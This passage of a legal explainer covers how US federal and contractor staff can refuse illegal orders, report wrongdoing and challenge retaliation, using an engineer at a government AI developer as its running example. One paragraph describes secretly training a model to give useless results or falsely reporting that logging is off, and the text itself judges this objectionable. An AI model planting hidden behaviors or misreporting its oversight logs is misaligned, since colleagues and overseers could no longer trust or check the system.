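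This argument does not help when the later violation is not a crime. The outcome is also less clear when a law places a duty on the agency and not on its staff. The regulation Rainey cited limited what an officer in his position could do, but the Privacy Act's ban on recording how people use their First Amendment rights applies to "each agency," so a government lawyer could say that an engineer cannot violate it. The engineer could reply that an agency can keep records only through the people who work for it, but would do better to rely mainly on the tax statutes, which apply to individual employees.

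A neighboring paragraph of section 2302 forbids reprisals against employees who refuse to engage in political activity, whether or not the activity is illegal. It might also help the engineer in the tax-records example if the superior wanted the ranking for an election campaign. It would be harder to use if the superior wanted the ranking to decide whom the government should investigate.

### When refusing is a duty

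The right-to-disobey provision permits refusal but never requires it. An employee who obeys an order to break a minor purchasing rule has chosen not to use that right and may be disciplined for breaking the rule, but has usually committed no crime. If obeying an order would be a crime, however, the employee has a legal duty not to obey, because criminal law applies to government staff too.

Many federal employees would say their duty comes from the oath. Civil servants and military officers swear the same one, set out in section 3331 of Title 5. They promise to "support and defend the Constitution" and to carry out their duties faithfully, but do not promise to obey the president or their superiors. Enlisted troops do promise to obey orders, but only "according to regulations and the Uniform Code of Military Justice." Contractors' employees generally take no such oath.

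The oath is a good reason to refuse an order, but it is a weak legal defense because it does not specify which orders violate the Constitution or who decides, and the official who gives a disputed order has taken the same oath. An employee who cites only the oath must still show that the order met the test in the right-to-disobey provision.

The Defense Department's Law of War Manual explicitly requires troops to refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war, such as an order to kill prisoners. Misusing tax records inside the United States is not a law-of-war violation, so the officer who controls the data in the running example would have to rely on ordinary criminal law and professional norms.

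That officer also risks much more by refusing than a civil servant does. Willfully disobeying a superior commissioned officer's lawful command carries up to five years' confinement in peacetime, and the Uniform Code allows the death penalty in time of war. The maximum for violating a lawful general order is two years. A civilian who wrongly refuses an order can lose a career, but refusal alone is not normally a crime.

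### Personal liability for obeying

An engineer who knowingly carries out the tax-records order could go to prison. A federal employee convicted of willfully disclosing tax information must also lose their job. Prosecutors could add a conspiracy charge, which requires an agreement to commit a crime and, under the general federal statute, some step toward it. Switching off the logs to hide the work might be such a step.

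These laws also apply to contractors. In 2024 a judge sentenced Charles Littlejohn, a contractor at the Internal Revenue Service, to five years in prison for leaking the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people. Someone who leaked such records under orders would commit the same offense, but the case does not show how a court would treat them, because Littlejohn acted on his own initiative.

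Contractor staff face more personal risk in civil court than federal employees do. If a federal employee unlawfully discloses someone's tax information, the taxpayer sues the government, but if the person responsible is not a federal employee, the taxpayer can sue that person directly. The statute makes an exception for good-faith mistakes about what the confidentiality rules allow.

Having followed orders is a weak defense for a civilian. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a navy captain liable for seizing a ship on the president's instructions, because the instructions went beyond what Congress had authorized. Under the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders after the Second World War, superior orders could reduce a sentence but not excuse a crime. An employee whose superior threatened dismissal usually cannot claim duress either, because that defense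 normally requires a threat of death or serious injury.

An employee has a better defense if they reasonably relied on someone who seemed to have the authority to approve the act. In 1971 Bernard Barker and Eugenio Martinez, recruited by a White House operative, broke into the office of a psychiatrist who had treated Daniel Ellsberg, the leaker of the Pentagon Papers. A federal appeals court reversed their convictions in 1976 because they might reasonably have believed the operation was authorized, but it upheld the conviction of John Ehrlichman, the presidential aide who had approved it. Later courts have read the Barker decision narrowly.

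Written legal approval gives more protection in practice. In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder said that the Justice Department would not prosecute interrogators who had stayed within its earlier legal advice in good faith, even though it had since withdrawn that advice. An engineer with a signed opinion approving the tax-records order could expect similar treatment, unless the opinion was so plainly wrong that nobody could have believed it. A manager's remark that "legal has cleared this" would give much less protection.

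The tax crimes require willfulness, which in most tax cases means knowingly violating a legal duty, so an engineer who sincerely believed the assurances might have a defense. One who wrote a memo explaining why the order was illegal and then carried it out would have given prosecutors strong evidence of willfulness. An employee who raises objections but follows the old advice to obey now and grieve later may therefore be in more legal danger than a colleague who never asked whether the order was legal.

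### The effect of a possible pardon

The president can remove most of this danger by pardoning people for federal crimes they have already committed, even before they are charged. This power extends to military cases. In 2019 President Trump pardoned Mathew Golsteyn, an Army officer who was awaiting trial for murder. A president cannot pardon a crime in advance, and nobody can enforce a promise of a later pardon. However, staff who have seen a president pardon loyal subordinates may expect a pardon without being promised one.

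A pardon does not cover state crimes or protect a contractor from a taxpayer's lawsuit. It can also make the recipient a more useful witness, because a person who no longer faces prosecution for something generally cannot refuse to testify about it on grounds of self-incrimination. A later administration or Congress might then learn who gave the order.

Even so, the possibility of a pardon makes obeying more attractive. An engineer who refuses may immediately lose a salary and spend years trying to recover it, and a pardon doesn't help with that. Obeying carries a criminal penalty, but prosecution is already unlikely to come soon because the Justice Department answers to the president who wanted the work done. The time limit for prosecuting a crime under the tax code is three years unless the code lists a longer one for that offense. It lists six years for evasion, false returns and several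 other common tax crimes, but not for unlawful disclosure. The time limit for prosecuting an unlawful disclosure made early in a presidential term could therefore expire, at least under the tax code, before another president took office.

The president faces even less legal risk. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for official acts, but did not extend it to subordinates. If the tax-records order came from the president, the engineer could be guilty of a crime for which the president could not be tried.

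### Ways of refusing

A written refusal that gives reasons has the best legal protection. It records the order, the refusal and the law the employee believed the order would break. It may also qualify for the separate protection for disclosures, which requires only a reasonable belief that wrongdoing has occurred or is about to occur. Section 2302, as printed in the House of Representatives report, counts any "formal or informal communication" as a disclosure, except in disputes about lawful policy. Congress made clear in 2012 that telling a supervisor counts, even if the supervisor took part in the wrongdoing. An engineer who is wrong about the law might therefore lose a claim based on the refusal but win one based on the disclosure. The disclosure would not stop the agency from trying to punish the mistaken refusal separately.

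An employee can ask for the order in writing before deciding whether to refuse. The request is not a refusal, and a superior who is uneasy about the order may then drop it. But the right-to-disobey provision does not invalidate oral orders, and an employee who does no work until a written version arrives may already be disobeying. If the superior will not write the order down, the employee can send an email that records the conversation and asks for corrections.

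Recusal means stepping aside from a matter so that someone else handles it. Federal ethics rules require it when an employee has certain financial interests in a decision, and sometimes when personal ties would make people doubt the employee's impartiality. The rules give no general right to step aside for reasons of conscience. A sympathetic manager may agree to reassign the engineer, which avoids a confrontation, but the work then goes to somebody less likely to object.

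Resignation is lawful for nearly every civilian and keeps the engineer from taking part in anything further. Federal personnel rules have long let employees state their reasons for resigning in their official records. But the Board treats a resignation as voluntary unless the employee can prove coercion, so someone who resigns usually gives up the chance to contest a dismissal. They also can no longer witness what happens in the workplace. Enlisted troops cannot simply quit, and military officers need permission to resign.

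Delay is tempting because it can look like ordinary bureaucracy. A short delay to get legal advice is easy to defend if the employee says openly what it is for. An employee who pretends to be working on the task has not refused the order, so legal protection for refusing does not apply. The agency can charge the employee with failure to follow instructions, which is easier to prove than insubordination because the agency does not have to show that the disobedience was intentional.

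Covert obstruction has the least protection and can be a crime. The engineer might secretly train the model to produce useless rankings, or report that the logs were off while leaving them on. Lying to the agency about this could violate the federal false-statements law, and damaging a government computer system or destroying its records could break other laws. Sabotaging defense material carries up to twenty years in prison if prosecutors can prove intent to obstruct national defense. The engineer could argue that the sabotage prevented a worse crime, but American courts rarely accept that defense from someone who had lawful alternatives.

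Sabotaging a model is also objectionable because other people may rely on it for unrelated work without knowing that an employee has given it a hidden behavior. Colleagues could not easily distinguish a well-meant hidden change from a malicious one. An engineer who can make such a change undetected has the kind of unchecked control over the model that a dishonest official would want.

Refusing as a group is more effective in practice but carries its own legal risk. It is a crime for federal employees to strike, punishable by up to a year and a day in prison. A team that declines one illegal task and carries on with everything else has a good argument that it is not on strike. It would still be prudent for members to refuse separately, each for their own legal reasons, and not to threaten to stop other work.

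### A written refusal of the tax-records order

The engineer in the running example might write something like this to the superior:

> On March 3 you told me to fine-tune the model on individual tax records so that it can rank critics of the administration, and to switch off logging. Please correct me in writing if I have misunderstood. I am declining this instruction. It would require me to inspect confidential tax information and put it into a system that reveals it to others. Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code forbids this, and I know of no exception that applies. Sections 7213 and 7213A make willful disclosure and inspection crimes. I also believe the ranking would violate the Privacy Act, because it would record how people exercise their First Amendment rights. I have not opened the records or changed the logging settings, and I will not switch off logging because that is part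 of the same task. If you believe there is legal authority for this work, please send it to me and I will read it today. I will continue with my other assignments. This is my understanding of what the law requires of me, not the agency's position.

The memo names specific laws and explains how the order would require the engineer personally to break them, because that is the test under the right-to-disobey provision. It leaves out the engineer's opinion of the administration, which an agency lawyer would use to present the refusal as a policy disagreement.

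The logging instruction might be lawful on its own, so in the memo the engineer refuses it only as part of the tax-records task. If the superior later gave a separate order to switch off logging for routine maintenance, the engineer would have to reconsider the question and would probably have to obey.

The last sentence is there because a 2025 executive order forbids employees to present their own legal views as the government's position. The memo contains no taxpayer's name or data, so sending it discloses nothing that section 6103 protects. If the project were classified, the engineer would have to write and store the memo on an approved system and could not take a copy home.

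The engineer could not truthfully write such a memo about the narrower order to remove the model's refusals on domestic surveillance requests. If the engineer asked about that order in writing and got no satisfactory answers, the remaining choices would be to do the work, ask for a transfer or resign.

### Telling other people that they may refuse

The right-to-disobey provision protects an employee's own refusal but does not mention encouraging colleagues to refuse. The main recent case on that subject is the lawsuit Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, filed over his video to troops.

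Within a week of the video, the Defense Department announced a review of Kelly's conduct and said it might recall him to active duty for a court-martial. On January 5, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured Kelly, began a process that could reduce Kelly's retirement rank and pay, and warned that further statements might lead to prosecution. Prosecutors also tried to indict Kelly, but a grand jury declined. Cronkite News (2026) called the refusal extremely unusual, in part because grand jurors hear only from the prosecution.

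Kelly sued, and on February 12 Judge Richard Leon granted a preliminary injunction that stopped the disciplinary action while the case continued. The government relied on *Parker v. Levy* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an Army doctor who had urged soldiers to refuse to fight in Vietnam. In *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth, et al* (2026), Leon found that courts had applied *Parker*'s reasoning only to people on active duty or to speech on military bases. Retirees also belong to civilian society, he wrote, and their speech does not threaten discipline in the same way. He thought the government's argument was even weaker against a member of Congress, whose job includes overseeing the military.

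Leon also refused to make Kelly go through the military's appeals process first. Hegseth had issued the censure and would have had the final say over any correction, so Leon thought an appeal would almost certainly fail.

The government appealed, and three judges of the D.C. Circuit heard the case on May 7. Reason's *D.C. Circuit Seems Disinclined To Let Pete Hegseth Punish a Senator* (2026) describes two of them as skeptical of Hegseth. Judge Nina Pillard said that the rule Kelly had stated was "something that's taught at Annapolis." Judge Florence Pan objected that retired officers would have to give up their rank and pay to repeat it. Judge Karen Henderson was more sympathetic to the government. She noted that a senator's words carry unusual influence. In her view, the military could also impose lesser penalties on retired officers because they remain subject to court-martial.

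Law360's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth, et al* (2026) reported that the panel seemed headed for a split decision. A search in early December 2026 found no ruling on the appeal.

Even a victory for Kelly might settle little for other retirees. According to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*, Pan said that the court might reject the government's argument without deciding what standard does apply to them. Leon's opinion does not bind other courts either, as the law professor Eugene Volokh pointed out in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees’ Speech?*

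The outcome matters to a government AI developer because retired officers often take jobs with defense agencies and their contractors. If the government won, a retired colonel who ran the developer's computing cluster might lose part of a military pension for telling colleagues that they could refuse illegal orders, even though the colonel now worked as a civilian. Courts already allow such punishment for officers who are still serving. One example in Leon's opinion is a reserve officer who had urged members of his squadron to disregard orders.

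Civil servants who never served in the military have some First Amendment protection when they speak as citizens on matters of public concern, but courts weigh their interest in speaking against the agency's interest in running its work efficiently. Under *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the First Amendment does not protect what they say as part of their official duties. An engineer who tells a colleague over lunch that the law allows employees to refuse illegal orders would have a reasonable case for First Amendment protection, but a compliance officer who says it in a staff briefing, as part of the job, would need the protection of a statute instead.

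## Reporting wrongdoing when the information is not classified

An employee who reports wrongdoing has broader protection than one who refuses an order, because a reasonable belief that wrongdoing occurred is enough, even if it proves wrong. Paragraph (b)(8) of section 2302 also protects reports that employees make as part of their jobs, which the First Amendment does not. The engineer told to remove the model's refusals has no clear right to refuse, but could report evidence that officials were using the model for illegal searches.

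### What makes a disclosure protected

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5*, the employee must reasonably believe that the information is evidence of at least one of these:

- a violation of a law, rule or regulation
- an abuse of authority
- gross mismanagement
- a gross waste of funds
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* also lists censorship of research, analysis or technical information. Congress added this category in 2012 to cover censorship that causes one of the other kinds of wrongdoing. It might protect a tester who reported a manager for ordering the deletion of results showing that a model was dangerous.

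Some of these terms are narrower than they sound. Under the Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a lawful policy counts as gross mismanagement only if reasonable people could not dispute that it was a mistake. An administrative judge's *Initial Decision* (2022) in a Merit Systems Protection Board case defines a gross waste of funds as spending well out of proportion to the benefit the government could expect. It defines abuse of authority as an arbitrary use of power that harms someone's rights or brings a gain to the official or the official's favorites.

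The tax-records order violates the tax code. It is also an abuse of authority, because officials would be using their power arbitrarily against critics.

Whether a belief is reasonable depends on what the employee knew and what they could readily have found out. Before reporting suspected misuse, an engineer should therefore read any project documents they are already entitled to open. It doesn't matter what the employee's motive was, whether the report was oral, whether someone else had already made the same report, or how long ago the events happened.

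When staff whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing make a report in the normal course of that work, they must also show that the agency acted in reprisal for it. This would probably apply to an internal auditor at a government AI developer, but not to a safety tester, who looks for faults in the model rather than misconduct by officials.

The statute excludes complaints about policy decisions that lawfully exercise an official's discretion. An engineer who objects that the developer should not build surveillance tools at all, even for searches under a warrant, is disagreeing with a policy. The same engineer would be disclosing a violation by reporting that officials are using the tools without the required warrants. The exclusion does not apply when the employee reasonably believes the policy involves one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing.

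### Risks of uncertain probability

Staff at an AI developer might often want to report a harm that has not happened and may never. The leading case on what makes a danger "substantial and specific" concerns Teresa Chambers, a former chief of the U.S. Park Police. In 2003 she told a Washington Post reporter and a congressional staffer that a lack of money had left parks and parkways around the capital short of officers. The Interior Department fired her the next year.

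The Board treated Chambers's statements as a policy dispute about budgets. The Federal Circuit ruled in 2008 that a policy decision can also create a danger, and that the Board had to assess that danger separately. The court said the assessment depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it might occur and how bad it would be. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify.

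When the case returned to the Federal Circuit, the court held in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) that one of Chambers's statements to the reporter was protected. She had said that accidents were up on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. This statement identified a place, a cause and a harm that had already occurred. Her statement that she had asked for $8 million more was not protected, because a budget figure alone does not disclose a danger.

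A forecast about an AI model fits this test badly. Suppose a tester thinks a new model might help an amateur make a biological weapon. The tester puts the chance of a mass-casualty attack within five years at 2 percent, and colleagues' estimates range from almost nothing to 20 percent. A risk analyst would take even a low estimate seriously because so many people could die. But the court considers likelihood and timing when deciding whether a danger is specific, and severity when deciding whether it is substantial. Since a danger must be both, the number of possible deaths may not make up for a vague probability. An agency lawyer would add that the harm depends on what an unknown user decides to do.

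But a 1978 Senate report, which the Federal Circuit quoted, said the law would protect a nuclear engineer who reported that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate. Reactor accidents are rare too, but that engineer can point to a defect. In another case, the Board protected a designer of body armor who reported that real mines were far more powerful than those the armor had to withstand. An AI tester could make a similar report if the developer had tested a model's safeguards only against crude attempts to get around them.

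The tester would therefore do better to report the defect without the forecast. Suppose the model gave usable instructions in nine of twenty tests, the filter meant to block them is off, and the release is on Monday. A report of those facts is much stronger than a 2 percent estimate, although it might still fail the legal test. No published decision appears to have applied that test to an AI model, and loosening it would probably take an act of Congress.

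Some serious misuse poses no danger to health or safety. Using a model to identify protesters may threaten their liberty without injuring anyone, so an engineer would have to report it as a violation of law or an abuse of authority.

### Whom to tell

An employee does not have to start with a supervisor and can report to several recipients at once. The table compares the recipients for unclassified information.

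| Recipient | What the employee may disclose with protection | Confidentiality of the employee's name | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Anything that no statute or presidential secrecy order specifically forbids disclosing | None | The supervisor must respond appropriately, but has no set procedure or deadline |
| Inspector general | Also information that such a statute or order covers | Confidential unless disclosure is unavoidable during the investigation | Nobody; the inspector general may investigate |
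| OSC | The same as for an inspector general | Confidential unless an imminent danger or crime makes disclosure necessary | OSC must review the report; the agency head must investigate if OSC refers it |
| Member of Congress | Any unclassified information | No legal guarantee | Nobody |
| Press | The same as for a supervisor | Only the reporter's promise | Nobody |

These rules bar an agency from punishing the employee, but criminal law still applies. An engineer who attached someone's tax return to a report could be committing a crime. The tax code lets a person who has access to returns under its rules give them to Congress's tax committees as evidence of misconduct, but an engineer who received them unlawfully might not qualify. Describing the order without attaching any records is safer.

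An inspector general can demand documents and interview staff, so the office is a natural place to report an order that came from a middle manager. It is less promising if the order came from the top. President Trump has fired nearly 20 inspectors general, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026), and in 2025 the administration put a hold on funding for the council that coordinates their work.

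Someone accusing the White House may want to go to Congress because it is outside the executive branch. A committee can subpoena witnesses and documents, but a single member, particularly one from the minority party, can do little more than ask questions and attract publicity. Members' offices can also be careless about protecting the names of people who contact them. In Chambers's case, the congressional staffer told Chambers's supervisor about their conversations.

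Confidentiality may not protect the engineer much, whoever receives the report. If only four people knew about the tax-records order, the superior could guess who reported it.

### When disclosure to the press is protected

The main case on disclosures to the press is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the same decision that defeated Timothy Rainey's claim. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed Robert MacLean and other air marshals about a plot to hijack airliners. A few days later it canceled all overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August. When MacLean asked why, a supervisor told him that the agency wanted to save money on hotels. MacLean then called the inspector general's office, where an agent told him that nothing could be done.

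After that, MacLean told an MSNBC reporter about the cancellations. Several members of Congress criticized them, and within 24 hours of the story the TSA put marshals back on the flights. The agency did not know who the source was. In 2004 MacLean appeared on television in disguise to criticize the marshals' dress code, and co-workers recognized his voice. During the investigation that followed, he admitted the earlier disclosure to MSNBC, and the TSA fired him in 2006.

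The exception for disclosures "specifically prohibited by law" covers only those prohibited by statute, so the TSA's regulation did not remove MacLean's protection. The government also argued that Congress had itself prohibited the disclosure by directing the TSA to write the regulation. The Court disagreed because Congress had left the agency to decide which disclosures would harm security. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with Justice Kennedy, thought Congress had made that decision itself, and noted that slightly different wording in the statute would probably have changed the result.

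A disclosure to the press is therefore protected if it reveals one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing, no statute specifically forbids it, and no executive order specifically requires secrecy for national defense or foreign affairs. Marking a document "sensitive" does not remove the protection.

The engineer could tell a reporter that a superior had ordered the tax-records work. Giving the reporter any taxpayer's details would not be protected, because section 6103 of the tax code specifically forbids it. The model's technical details are a harder case if the government took the model over from a company. Another federal statute makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, and the government would probably argue that this counts as a specific prohibition too.

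A president could remove the protection for staff at a government AI developer who disclose information to the press, without classifying any of it. The Court said that an executive order could forbid the same disclosures as the TSA's regulations and would "undoubtedly" create an exception to the protection. An order requiring secrecy about the capabilities of frontier models in the interest of national defense would presumably do the same. Staff would still be protected if they reported unclassified information to an inspector general, OSC or Congress.

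A nondisclosure agreement is a weaker legal obstacle, though it may frighten people. In 2026 the Office of Personnel Management proposed that all federal workers sign one. The proposal received more than 30,000 comments, and critics said it would deter whistleblowers (Wagner, 2026, *Lawmakers, unions and civil society groups urge withdrawal of governmentwide NDA plan*). In November two House Democrats introduced a bill to deny the plan funding (Wagner, 2026, *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge*).

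A nondisclosure agreement is not a statute, so under *MacLean* it should not remove protection for a disclosure to the press. Section 2302 also forbids agencies to enforce an agreement that stops employees from reporting wrongdoing to Congress, OSC or an inspector general, or that omits a standard statement of whistleblowers' rights. But an engineer who has signed an agreement may remember promising to stay silent and forget that there are exceptions.

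### The engineer's report at the Office of Special Counsel

Section 1213 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code sets out what OSC does with a report of wrongdoing. Suppose the engineer receives the tax-records order on March 3 and files a report through OSC's website the next day.

OSC has 45 days, until April 18, to decide whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that the information discloses wrongdoing. This is a stricter test than reasonable belief, so OSC may drop a report that still protects the engineer from punishment. OSC has no power to stop the training during the review, so the developer could finish the ranking first.

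The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (OSC) refers few of the disclosures it receives to agency heads. In fiscal 2025, OSC reported receiving 2,535 new disclosures and closing 2,609, including some from the previous year. It referred 23, fewer than one for every hundred it received. In fiscal 2022, it made 27 referrals but received only 928 disclosures.

The additional reports may have been weaker on average, but a staff shortage could also explain why referrals did not rise. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* puts the Disclosure Unit's staff at about ten for fiscal 2026. OSC still decided 97 percent of cases within 45 days in fiscal 2025, which leaves little time for a complicated technical report. The engineer should therefore explain in plain language what fine-tuning is and why the order breaks the law.

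The tax-records report would have a good chance of referral because the violation is clear. A report that a superior had removed the model's refusals would probably not be referred without evidence of what users then did. In that case OSC could pass the report to the agency informally, but only with the engineer's consent. Otherwise it would have to tell the engineer why it was taking no further action and name other offices to try.

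OSC's leadership could also affect the outcome. In May 2026 its acting head was Jamieson Greer, the U.S. Trade Representative and a member of the president's cabinet.

OSC may reveal the engineer's name without consent if it decides that an "imminent violation of any criminal law" makes this necessary. The tax-records order is an imminent crime, so the exception could apply to the report for which the engineer most needs confidentiality.

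**Investigation by the agency, until June 17.** If OSC finds a substantial likelihood of wrongdoing, it sends the information to the head of the agency, who must investigate and sign a written report within 60 days. The report must describe the evidence, list any apparent violations and set out what the agency will do about them. The agency head has this duty only if the information comes from a current or former employee of the agency, an applicant for a job there, or another federal employee who learned of it through their work. If a contractor's employee reported the same order, OSC could forward the information, but the agency head would only have to say what action the agency was taking.

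OSC can agree in writing to a longer deadline. In Federal News Network's *Office of Special Counsel has ‘growing staffing concerns’ amid record caseload*, Special Counsel Hampton Dellinger said OSC had begun to look at extension requests "differently." It had also started posting public summaries of some cases where an agency was late. President Trump fired Dellinger in February 2025.

Agencies sometimes confirm allegations against themselves. The agencies themselves found at least some wrongdoing in 30 of the 49 reports that OSC sent to the president and Congress in fiscal 2025. They found none in 17, and OSC's table does not account for the other two. Dividing the 30 by the 2,535 disclosures received that year would not give a success rate. OSC made only 23 referrals in fiscal 2025, so at least some of the 49 reports must have answered referrals from earlier years. Over four years, agencies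 confirmed at least part of the allegations in about two-thirds of the reports with a recorded result.

That rate is encouraging, but it comes from a small group of cases that OSC had already judged strong. Those cases also tend to involve a different kind of wrongdoing from the tax-records case. OSC's examples from 2025 include active mines that regulators had falsely listed as abandoned, and a research center with broken elevators and no running water. An agency head can admit to such failures without admitting to having ordered them. In the tax-records case, the agency head might be investigating their own instruction. If the Attorney General had issued an opinion approving the order, the agency's investigators would have to treat it as controlling and might report no violation.

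OSC normally gives the whistleblower a copy of the agency's report and 15 days to comment, so the engineer would have until July 2. The engineer could point out, for example, that investigators never looked at the training data. But if the agency finds evidence that the order was criminal and refers it to the Attorney General, the engineer does not receive the report and cannot comment on it. The Justice Department, which may have approved the order, would then decide whether to prosecute.

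**Report to the president and Congress.** OSC then decides whether the agency's findings "appear reasonable" and whether the report contains everything the law requires. It can ask the agency to supplement the report but cannot make it change its conclusions. OSC sends the report, the engineer's comments and any comments of its own to the president and the responsible congressional committees, and posts the report and the engineer's comments on its website. If the agency never reports, OSC must send the original allegation to the president and the committees and tell them the agency failed to respond.

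Agencies can still dispute the criticism. When OSC raised compliance concerns about AbilityOne, a federal disability employment program, the commission that runs it replied in August 2026 that many of the concerns dated from periods of disruption such as the pandemic (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal disability employment program faced widespread compliance problems, whistleblower investigation finds*).

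Neither the president nor the committees have to act on the report. If the president gave the tax-records order, only Congress is likely to act, and on this timetable it would not hear from OSC before July if each side used all its time. The engineer could have told the same committees about the order on March 4, with protection against retaliation, and can report to both them and OSC.

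## Challenging retaliation in the ordinary civil service

Suppose the engineer in the running example refuses the tax-records order in writing on March 4 and reports it to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) the same day. On March 20 the agency dismisses the engineer for failing to follow instructions. To try to get the job back, the engineer has to file a separate complaint about the dismissal, because the report to OSC concerned only the order. A decision could easily take a year.

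### From the dismissal to a court

Some staff can skip OSC and appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), usually within 30 days. The agency must then prove the misconduct it alleged, and the employee can raise retaliation as a defense. Most excepted-service staff gain this right of appeal only after two years. The engineer, who joined eighteen months ago, does not have it.

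Employees who can appeal a dismissal directly to the Board generally must choose between that appeal and a complaint to OSC. If they go to OSC first, the Board will later consider only whether the dismissal was retaliation, and the agency will not have to prove its original charge.

The direct appeal to the Board is also becoming available in fewer cases. In July 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) finalized four regulations that move several kinds of appeal from the Board to itself, as Wagner (2026) reported in *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*. OPM had earlier proposed this change for appeals over layoffs and appeals by probationary employees. A regulation cannot abolish the route through OSC, because Congress established it by statute.

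This second route, the individual right of action, has let employees bring their own retaliation cases over disclosures since 1989. In 2012 Congress extended it to people punished for refusing unlawful orders. Before then, someone in the engineer's position depended on OSC to bring the case.

**Complaint to OSC, March 23.** The complaint should list every report, refusal and punishment, because the Merit Systems Protection Board will not consider matters the employee never raised with OSC. The Board's *Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026) describes a Veterans Health Administration physician who lost in the Federal Circuit partly for this reason. The engineer should therefore mention both the memo to the superior and the report to OSC, and identify the memo as both a refusal and a disclosure.

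A stay suspends a personnel action while OSC investigates. OSC can ask the agency to agree to one and, if the agency declines, apply to the Board, where a single member can order a 45-day stay. The stay takes effect automatically if no member rejects the request within three working days. If OSC obtained a stay on March 30, the engineer would be back on the payroll until May 14, and the Board could extend the stay. But it would not stop the work on the tax records, and the agency might still keep the engineer away from the model.

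Stays are rare. In fiscal 2025 the U.S. Office of Special Counsel negotiated 44 with agencies and obtained eight from the Board, more than in the previous four years combined. Early that year Special Counsel Hampton Dellinger won stays for six dismissed probationary employees and then for thousands at the Agriculture Department, so his requests probably account for most of the eight.

**Investigation.** OSC can interview witnesses, demand documents and try to negotiate a settlement. One OSC settlement in fiscal 2025 involved an agency's chief financial officer who had complained to the agency's leaders, its inspector general and Congress. The agency suspended the officer's security clearance, later dismissed the officer, and paid $600,000 to settle.

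**Appeal to the Board, from July 21.** After 120 days, the engineer can appeal to the Board without OSC. OSC may well still be investigating then, because the law gives it up to 240 days. If OSC closes the case sooner, the engineer has about two months to appeal. The engineer can now ask the Board for a stay without OSC's help, but must show a substantial likelihood of winning.

**Hearing.** An administrative judge, a career employee of the Board, first checks that the claim is specific enough to proceed. Each side can then demand documents and question witnesses under oath. This is often the employee's first chance to see what managers wrote to one another before the dismissal.

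The Board aims for a first decision within 120 days, which would be November 18. According to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Annual Performance Report for FY 2025* (2026), its judges met that target in 55.8 percent of cases. That figure overstates how quickly judges decide contested cases, because it includes thousands of appeals they dismissed without deciding who was right. In the Partnership for Public Service's *The Merit Systems Protection Board 101*, former Board vice chairman Ray Limon advised many employees to expect to wait six months to a year or more. On that estimate, the engineer would get a decision between January and July of the following year, or later.

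**Review and appeal.** The losing side has 35 days to ask the Board's members to review the decision. The engineer can instead let the judge's decision become final and appeal directly to a federal appeals court. Most Board cases go to the Federal Circuit, but an employee whose case concerns only whistleblower retaliation or a protected refusal can choose a regional appeals court. The court reviews only the existing record, so the engineer needs to present all useful evidence to the administrative judge.

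If the engineer wins, the Board can order reinstatement, back pay, lawyers' fees and compensation for other losses, but it cannot order the agency to delete the ranking.

### What each side must prove

The engineer has to show three things, each as more likely than not: that they made a protected disclosure or refusal, that they were punished, and that the two were linked. The disclosure or refusal need only have been a "contributing factor," meaning that it played some part in the decision to punish them.

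Employees can often prove the connection between a disclosure and a punishment by showing that the official who punished them knew about the disclosure and acted soon afterwards. The law lets the Board infer the connection from those two facts. The superior received the engineer's memo on March 4, and the dismissal followed sixteen days later, so the connection should be easy to prove.

Secrecy may prevent retaliation, but if the engineer had only reported the order to OSC in confidence, retaliation would be harder to prove because the superior could deny knowing about the report. The memo solves this problem but identifies the engineer.

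The agency must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway. This standard is stricter than "more likely than not" but looser than the criminal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt". Judges usually look at how well the evidence supports the agency's stated reason, how strong a motive the officials had to retaliate, and how the agency treated similar employees who had not reported anything.

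In the tax-records case, the agency's stated reason is the refusal itself. If obeying would have required the engineer to break the law, the right-to-disobey provision forbids that reason. The agency would need another one, such as poor work or a security breach, and evidence from before March 3 would make it most convincing. In *Sadler v. Department of the Army* (2025), the Federal Circuit ruled for the Army partly because managers had discussed disciplining the employee for insubordination before he did anything the law protects. A February email complaining about the engineer's missed deadlines could help the agency in the same way.

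An agency lawyer might also argue that the developer would have dismissed the engineer for refusing the logging instruction, regardless of the tax records. The engineer could point out that the memo treats the logging and the tax records as one task, and ask whether the developer had ever dismissed anyone else over a single logging setting.

The engineer has a much weaker case if the order is the narrower one, to remove the model's refusals on domestic surveillance requests. If the engineer refuses that order and also reports evidence of illegal searches, the law may protect the report but probably not the refusal. The agency can argue that it would dismiss anyone who refused a lawful order, whether or not they had reported anything. An engineer who reported the searches but carried out the order would have a better retaliation claim, although the model would then be easier to misuse.

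The Federal Circuit's decision in *Biswas v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2025) shows that a dismissal can stand even when the employee wins the legal argument. The Board had treated the employee's emails to the department's secretary as insubordinate. The court disagreed, because agencies may not forbid employees to report wrongdoing outside the chain of command. But it upheld the dismissal because the Board had enough other evidence that the department would have dismissed the employee even without the disclosure.

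### How often employees win

Congress designed these burdens to favor employees, but employees rarely win when a judge decides the case. The table uses figures from the Merit Systems Protection Board to show how the Board's administrative judges resolved claims of retaliation for disclosures in fiscal 2025, in appeals decided on the merits.

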